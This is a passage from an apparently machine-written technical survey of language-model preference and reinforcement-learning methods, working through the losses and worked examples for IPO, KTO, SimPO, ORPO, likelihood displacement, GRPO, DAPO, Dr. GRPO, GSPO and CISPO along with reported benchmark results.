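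That proviso fails when one response always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the reward gap grows, and no finite gap minimises it. In DPO the gap is a log-ratio, so training pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero however large $\beta$ is. Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look so. If 80% of judges prefer A and a developer asks three of them, all three choose A about half the time. Many datasets record only one judgment per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a separate reward model is less prone to this problem, because in practice developers regularise it and its rewards stay finite.

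Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big(g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\bigg], \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the regularisation, as $\beta$ does in DPO. Training now moves the gap towards a target of $1/(2\tau)$ and reduces it if it overshoots. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 73% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 52.5% at $\tau = 5$. DPO gives it 100% in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training small policies with three or four possible actions, and left language models to later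 work.

### KTO and single labels

People who use a chatbot rarely compare two answers, but they often approve or disapprove of one. DPO can't use a rating of a single answer because its normalising constant cancels only between two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for such ratings in *KTO*. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point.

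KTO compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point $z$, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This is the same as the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, so $z$ is in effect a baseline. The value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

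and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. The two constants let developers compensate for a dataset with far more labels of one kind. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for improving the factual accuracy of reasoning models, builds on KTO and cites its robustness to such imbalance.

As a side effect of its S-shaped value function, KTO gives an example the most weight when its implicit reward equals $z$, and less as the reward moves away from $z$ in either direction. A good response with a reward 5 below $z$ gets less than 3% of the maximum weight, whereas a pair that DPO misranks by 5 gets almost full weight. Giving such examples little weight helps if they are mislabelled but hurts if they are merely difficult.

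Splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example discards which response went with which. Even so, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and still matched it after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. They also tested a cruder method, an offline variant of PPO that gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, so much of DPO's benefit may not depend on estimating rewards precisely. However, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged all the methods to be virtually no better than SFT alone, so ties at those sizes are weak evidence.

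### SimPO, ORPO and the reference model

A subtler problem is that the implicit reward can favour a response the policy is less likely to generate, because it measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the preferred one, and training reduces this to twice as likely. The implicit reward now favours the preferred response, but the policy still generates the rejected one more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss while the rejected response remains more likely. With $\tau = 0.5$ and the same reference model, a perfect IPO fit leaves the rejected response 3.7 times as likely as the preferred one.

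Simple preference optimisation, introduced in *SimPO* (2024), drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big) - \gamma\Big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

The reward that training raises is then closely tied to the likelihood that guides generation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that DPO often violates this match. Dividing by the length $|y|$ is necessary because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. A preferred response of 100 tokens averaging −1.0 has a total of −100, while a rejected one of 20 tokens averaging −1.5 has a total of −30, so the preferred response is ahead per token but behind in total. The margin $\gamma$ sets the target size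 of the per-token lead after scaling by $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ the two rewards differ by 1, so with $\gamma = 1$ the pair still gets half the maximum weight.

Leaving out the reference model also saves memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. This advantage depends partly on how developers implement DPO. According to a footnote in *SimPO*, DPO can be just as memory-efficient if developers run the reference model separately from the optimisation, though this isn't standard practice. SimPO's drawback is that nothing in the loss ties the policy to its starting point, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that aggressive training can be less stable than with DPO.

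Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes a training stage as well. DPO normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and SFT uses no examples of bad answers. ORPO does both jobs at once, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, describe. Its loss is the SFT loss on the preferred response plus a term that contrasts the pair:

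$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\, \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

In this formula, $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If $p(y)$ is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the contrast term is $-\lambda \log 0.8$, or about $0.22\lambda$.

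SLiC-HF, a contemporary of DPO, had already mixed imitation with comparison. Its loss combines an SFT term with a contrast term that falls to zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by a set margin (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

### When the preferred response also loses probability

DPO's loss constrains only the relative probability of two responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less probable. In Xu and colleagues' three-response example, most of the probability went to a response that nobody had judged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO has the same problem, since it also controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

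In practice, the preferred response regularly becomes less likely during direct preference optimisation. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without any of the causes proposed earlier, which were limited model capacity, the initial SFT stage, and interference between many examples and tokens. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability went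 to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

A language model summarises the text so far as a vector $h$, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector. DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

Suppose the vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes", where the first coordinate separates negative answers from positive ones. "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), because the first coordinates cancel. Moving $h$ in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2 units and "Yes" by 4, and lowers "Never" by 2. A token's probability rises only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average. If "No" starts at 0.6, "Yes" at 0.3 and "Never" at 0.1, that average is 2.2, so "No" loses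 probability and "Yes" gains it.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two responses are to the model, which they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses. Researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by the score computed from these sums, then trained separately on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, though in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits separating the two responses was not a useful predictor of these changes.

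The most worrying result is that safety training with DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. To increase refusals, the team sampled two responses to each request, ranked refusals above compliance, and ran DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". These pairs came from the models themselves, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the failure.

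Adding an SFT term on the preferred response stopped the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. DPO also worked well on a separate set of human-labelled pairs drawn from many models.

It is less clear how often displacement does harm. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected responses lost likelihood on test data as well as training data, and traced this to developers building datasets such as UltraFeedback by having several models answer the same prompt. Yet DPO has improved many instruction-following models, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Their analysis extends to IPO and SimPO, but they left KTO and ORPO for later work, though ORPO already contains the SFT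 term that helped in their experiments.

### The original evidence for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO by training models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, which included several other methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It beat PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward and DPO learned only from preferences.

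On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference and PPO won 26%. Further SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve results, which suggests that DPO's improvement came from contrasting them with rejected summaries.

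These results are strong evidence that DPO needs little compute and is easy to run, since the team barely tuned it, but weaker evidence that it produces better models. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the team found no settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat the pretrained Pythia-2.8B, and they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in for PPO. A year later, Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully, and it beat DPO.

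### OffSeeker

Training agents is a harder test of offline methods because agents have to act over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web and read pages until it can answer a difficult question. Online training is expensive for this task because every sampled attempt calls a paid search service. Fifty steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

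They instead generated 66,000 research questions and had proprietary models attempt them. They kept 33,000 good attempts and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Qwen3-8B. This model then made several attempts at each question, and another model scored them. The team paired the two best attempts with the two worst, discarded pairs without a clear difference in score, and ran DPO on the remaining pairs, about 21,000. The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose developers used online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

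| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and each of the two agents leads on three benchmarks. OffSeeker scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, which is four times its size and was trained with online reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter research agent can evidently compete with others of its size without online training.

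The comparison somewhat understates OffSeeker's cost. Zhou and colleagues list its search cost as zero, which leaves out the searches that produced the data. Their questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls each. If all of those were searches at the team's price of $1 per thousand, the 33,000 demonstrations alone would have cost about $370, roughly as much as the GRPO run. However, the data are now public, so other teams can train on them without paying for the searches again.

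It is also hard to tell from these results how much online training would have added. The benchmark table has no version of OffSeeker trained with GRPO from the same SFT model, and online training had mixed effects on the other agents. On BrowseComp-ZH, online reinforcement learning left DeepDive-9B almost unchanged, moving it from 15.7 to 15.1, but raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1, a gain more than six times as large as the one OffSeeker got from DPO.

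## The case for sampling answers and comparing their scores

DPO saves compute by not sampling new responses during training. Group methods still sample new responses but drop the value model, using the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline instead. Advocates think this baseline is good enough for most purposes, especially in RLVR, where a checker can score another response with almost no compute.

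*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, the best-known group method. GRPO was designed to avoid using a value model, which takes up memory and is difficult to make accurate at every token.

RLVR works best when answers have a standard form. For *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University collected about 17,000 competition problems and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer is an integer. For example, one problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, the solver must write that answer as k − m√n and give k + m + n, which is 19, so the checker only has to compare two integers.

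### From REINFORCE to leave-one-out baselines

The simplest baseline for REINFORCE is the average reward over the batch, but this ignores how hard each prompt is. Suppose a policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.5. A wrong answer to the harder prompt then gets a coefficient of −0.5, although its advantage is only −0.1. A prompt can have many wrong answers, and strongly penalising whichever ones are sampled adds noise that cancels only over many samples.

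RLOO gives each prompt its own baseline. It samples $G$ responses to the prompt and compares each one's reward, $R_i$, with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

A response has no influence on its own baseline, so the average update is exactly right. GRPO instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

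$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \mu)^2}$$

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage.

### Eight answers, two of them correct

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, and a checker gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones a reward of 0. RLOO's baseline for a correct answer is 1/7, because one of the other seven answers is correct. For a wrong answer, the baseline is 2/7, because two of the other seven are correct. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

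| | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Subtracting the group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO and mean subtraction differ only by a constant. The group's rewards add up to $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, and dividing by $G$ gives the mean, so

$$R_i - \mu = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

For a group of eight the constant is 7/8, and 0.857 × 7/8 = 0.75. Including a response in its own baseline therefore shrinks every update by an eighth, which a slightly higher learning rate cancels. GRPO also divides by $\sigma_R$, which here multiplies both mean-subtracted values by 2.31. No single learning rate can undo this division, because $\sigma_R$ varies from prompt to prompt.

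The division conveniently makes the reward's scale irrelevant. DAPO's checker returns −1 rather than 0 for a wrong answer, which would double RLOO's advantages but leaves GRPO's unchanged.

### GRPO's full objective

GRPO puts its advantages into PPO's clipped objective, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is again the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\sum_{i,\,t} \frac{m_{i,t} - \beta\, \hat D_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\bigg], \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

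The sum runs over every token $t$ of every response $i$ in the group, and $\beta\, \hat D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty. GRPO adds it to the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. Shao and colleagues estimate it at each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Unlike a plain log-ratio, this estimate is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19.

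DeepSeekMath applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, using about 144,000 questions and sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the training data. These figures compare GRPO with SFT, not with PPO. The rewards came from a learned model, so a group baseline doesn't require a program that checks answers.

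GRPO can also use separate scores for each step of a solution, which gives some of the finer credit that advocates of value models want. Shao and colleagues normalise the step scores across the group and give each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, their tokens get advantages of −0.4, −0.9 and 0.3. This requires another learned network to score the steps.

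### The standard-deviation identity

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the contrast between correct and wrong answers.

Suppose a fraction $\mu$ of the group is correct, so that $\sigma_R^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$. Write $u_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, and $\bar u_+$ and $\bar u_-$ for its averages over the correct and wrong answers. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-\mu)/\sigma_R$ and each wrong one has $-\mu/\sigma_R$. The update for the prompt is then

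$$
\begin{aligned}
g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i u_i &= \mu \cdot \frac{1-\mu}{\sigma_R}\,\bar u_+ \;-\; (1-\mu)\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma_R}\,\bar u_- \\
&= \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma_R}\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-) \\
&= \sigma_R\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)
\end{aligned}
$$

Without the division, the same steps give $\sigma_R^2\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)$. For a given group, the division changes how far the policy moves but not the direction. The table gives the multiplier for a group of eight. The multiplier is symmetric, so it is the same for five correct answers as for three.

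| Correct answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Subtracting the mean only | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The identity is exact for the first gradient step on a batch, ignoring the KL penalty and the division by response length. Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as the size of the update, which slightly overstates its role. The update's size also depends on the magnitude of the contrast $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$, which varies between prompts in a language model.

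### Why the division changes the objective

Subtracting a baseline changes only the noise in the updates. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises.

Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. The policy-gradient identity gives $\nabla p = p\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{correct}]$. The average of $u$ over all answers is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{wrong}] = -\nabla p/(1-p)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the average contrast:

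$$\mathbb{E}[\bar u_+ - \bar u_-] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

In a large group, $\sigma_R^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the contrast by $\sigma_R^2$ leaves $\nabla p$, so a method that only subtracts the mean climbs the success rate itself. GRPO multiplies by $\sigma_R$ and gets

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

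Bay and Yearick credit this large-group result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every problem, but they weight progress differently. GRPO gives an extra percentage point of success rate a weight of 2 on a prompt the policy solves half the time, and 4.6 on one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so these prompt weights can decide which way training moves. For example, a step might raise one prompt's success rate from 50% to 52% and lower another's from 5% to 4%. The average success rate rises, but the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ falls by about 0.008, so the step makes GRPO's objective worse.

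Small groups weaken the effect. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO's average update is 93% of its large-group size for a prompt the model answers correctly half the time, but only 54% for one it answers correctly 5% of the time, because many groups for the harder prompt contain no correct answer. The harder prompt's weight is then about 1.3 times that of the easier one, compared with 2.3 times in large groups. Subtracting only the mean reduces every prompt's average update to 7/8 of its large-group size.

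In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this reweighting a difficulty bias and remove the division. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), has the same advantage as RLOO up to the constant. Lambert sees a drawback in the change, because it gives less weight to hard problems with one correct answer in the group, which may be the most useful kind of training example.

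Bay and Yearick offer some support for keeping the division by $\sigma_R$. They simulated training on 6,000 prompts with eight answers each, and the success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But each prompt had its own policy, which was a single number, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. GRPO also takes steps at least twice as large at the same learning rate, since $\sigma_R$ is never above 0.5. The simulation therefore does not show whether a language model would benefit from the extra weight on hard problems.

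### Groups that all score alike

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When the policy samples eight answers to a prompt, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is 0.8% if it solves the prompt half the time, 10% if it solves it a quarter of the time, and 66% if it solves it 5% of the time.

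How much sampling this wastes depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each one in 64 attempts. At a group size of 8, the formula predicts that 44% of groups would produce no update, and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The predicted share falls to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. It can't fall below 11% on these records, because Llama failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and solved another 7.2% every time.

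These figures describe one fixed model. During training, more groups become entirely correct as the policy improves, so a problem set that suits the model at the start gradually stops being useful.

DAPO deals with this by dynamic sampling. It discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these would contribute nothing, and keeps sampling prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups to train on. Without dynamic sampling, if 44% of the groups in a batch of 512 are uniform, only about 287 are left to average over, and the update is noisier.

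The drawback is that the model must generate more answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this overhead, and DAPO needed 3.5 times as many samples in Bay and Yearick's simulation. The DAPO team, however, found that training time barely changed, because a few very long answers determine how long each round of generation takes, and the run needed fewer updates.

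### What each part of DAPO added

The team started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which reached 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO. They then added one change at a time, sampling 16 answers to each prompt.

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
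| Average the loss over tokens rather than responses | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, 8 points. Two changes to the treatment of overlong answers together added 9, and neither concerns the advantage formula. The default setup penalised every truncated answer, including those whose reasoning was sound. The new penalty grows gradually, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching −1 at 20,480, so an answer halfway between loses 0.5.

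Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 loses its gradient once it passes 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. In early runs with the tighter limit, the policy's answers to some prompts became nearly identical, which also makes uniform groups more common.

The table doesn't reliably show which change matters most. The team added the changes in a fixed order, so the gain from the last one may depend on those before it. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 points is between two and three problems.

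### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

GRPO's objective divides each response's loss by its length, $|y_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets −0.0058, and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. Training therefore penalises each token less when a wrong answer is longer. Among correct answers, the same division makes training favour short ones, since each of their tokens gets a larger positive share of the advantage.

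Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives all tokens in a group equal weight, but as the formula stands, a token in a group of long answers still has less weight than one in a group of short answers.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Many researchers had taken longer responses as a sign that models were learning to reason at greater length, but this result suggests that part of the growth came from GRPO's loss function.

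Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it, so the bias isn't specific to GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the longer outputs largely to training on wrong answers, because fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers also produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

There is less evidence that removing the bias makes a model more accurate. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the unbiased loss to repeat its comparison of training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends. Liu and colleagues did raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3% after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, using the same prompt template before and after. However, they found that the model's average score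 on five benchmarks before training ranged from 0% to 38.2% depending on the template, so gains on models like this one are an unreliable measure of any algorithm. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO mainly for runs in which answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

### GSPO and the ratio for a whole response

Importance ratios start to matter after the first gradient step on a batch. GRPO computes one for every token, although the reward is given to the whole response. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a mismatch that can destabilise training. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small change in the parameters can send a token through different sub-networks and sharply change its probability.

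Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a single ratio per response in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO. It is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO clips this number and applies it to every token in the response. Because the number is an average per token, the limits have to be very tight. Lambert lists defaults of 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a response of 1,000 tokens, these limits let the probability of the whole response change by a factor of between about 0.74 and 1.49.

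Suppose one token in such a response becomes three times as likely and the probabilities of the others don't change. If the answer was wrong, GRPO triples the gradient that makes that token less likely. GSPO's ratio is only 1.0011, so a single token can no longer dominate the update. If the answer was right, GRPO drops that token's gradient and keeps the other 999, but GSPO's ratio is over the limit, so the whole response contributes no gradient. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) raises a related criticism, that extreme tokens can still dominate a response's overall likelihood.

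GSPO also keeps the length bias. Differentiating $\rho_i$ brings down a factor of $1/|y_i|$, so tokens in long responses again count for less.

The Qwen team reports that GSPO trains more efficiently than GRPO, performs better, and keeps mixture-of-experts training stable without special measures. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained on a sequence of tasks, uses GSPO at every stage because token ratios can accumulate over long episodes and make gradients unstable.

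### CISPO and tokens that keep their gradient

Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) keeps a ratio for each token but changes what happens at the limit. PPO and GRPO remove a token's gradient once it has moved far enough. CISPO caps the weight and keeps the gradient:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \text{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\bigg]$$

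Here $\hat\rho_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats this ratio as a constant. Take a token in a correct answer whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.015, a ratio of 1.5. GRPO and DAPO drop this token from the update. With a cap of 2, CISPO gives it a weight of 1.5, and if its probability reaches 0.04, the weight is 2 rather than 4. Capping the weight introduces some bias but limits the variance. Rare tokens benefit most, and Lambert notes that these can include key reasoning steps.

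MiniMax introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and tested it on the same base model, mathematics data and AIME exam as DAPO. CISPO scored higher than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and matched DAPO in half as many, though the exam has only 30 problems. Khatri and colleagues (2025) provide broader support. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), they found that CISPO performed best in the long run among the past year's algorithms.

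### Which choices have lasted

The methods make separate choices about the advantage, the averaging and the ratio, so developers can mix them.

| Method | Advantage | Loss averaged over | Ratio | Past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Reward minus the others' mean | Responses, tokens summed | None | Not applicable |
| GRPO | Divided by standard deviation | Each response's tokens | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
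| Dr. GRPO | Reward minus group mean | A fixed length | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| DAPO | As GRPO, mixed groups only | The group's tokens | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| GSPO | As GRPO | Each response's tokens | Per response | Response loses its gradient |
| CISPO | As GRPO | The group's tokens | Per token | Weight stops growing |

Later methods have kept the group baseline more consistently than other components. GSPO and CISPO both use it, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) applies CISPO to a later family of models. *DISPO* (2026) starts from CISPO and sets separate limits for correct and incorrect answers, but keeps the group baseline, the averaging over the group's tokens and DAPO's dynamic sampling. This reuse is evidence that the choices work at scale, though a team can keep a component without testing whether it is still needed.

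Clipping has changed much more. It matters only when the policy has changed since it generated the answers, and runs differ in how many updates they make before generating new ones. Shao and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, while the DAPO team took 16. Lambert adds that GSPO and CISPO came from teams training large mixture-of-experts models, and that smaller experiments may benefit less from these methods.

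According to Lambert, much of the recent work on algorithms deals with a different source of mismatch. Large systems generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. This mismatch undermines the proof that a baseline is harmless, because the proof assumes that the answers come from the policy itself.

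Suppose that at some point in an answer the training software gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the generating software gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both tokens lead to correct answers with an advantage of +0.75, and one parameter trades them off with gradients of +0.5 and −0.5. The average update should be zero, but it is 0.75 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.075 towards the first token, only because the generating software produces that token more often. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't correct this, because it makes advantages average zero over whole answers, not over the continuations of one partial answer.

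A common remedy multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap such as 2. In the example, the ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, both below the cap, so the drift disappears. When a ratio exceeds the cap, some drift remains. In 2026, Marek and Ryabinin proposed a further correction called score centring, which subtracts the average gradient under the generating software (0.1 in the example) from each token's gradient. Storing the full probability distribution for every token would take a lot of space, so in practice the system records probabilities for only the most likely tokens and approximates the rest. Lambert reports that many leading labs already use score centring.

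## Supervised fine-tuning read as reinforcement learning

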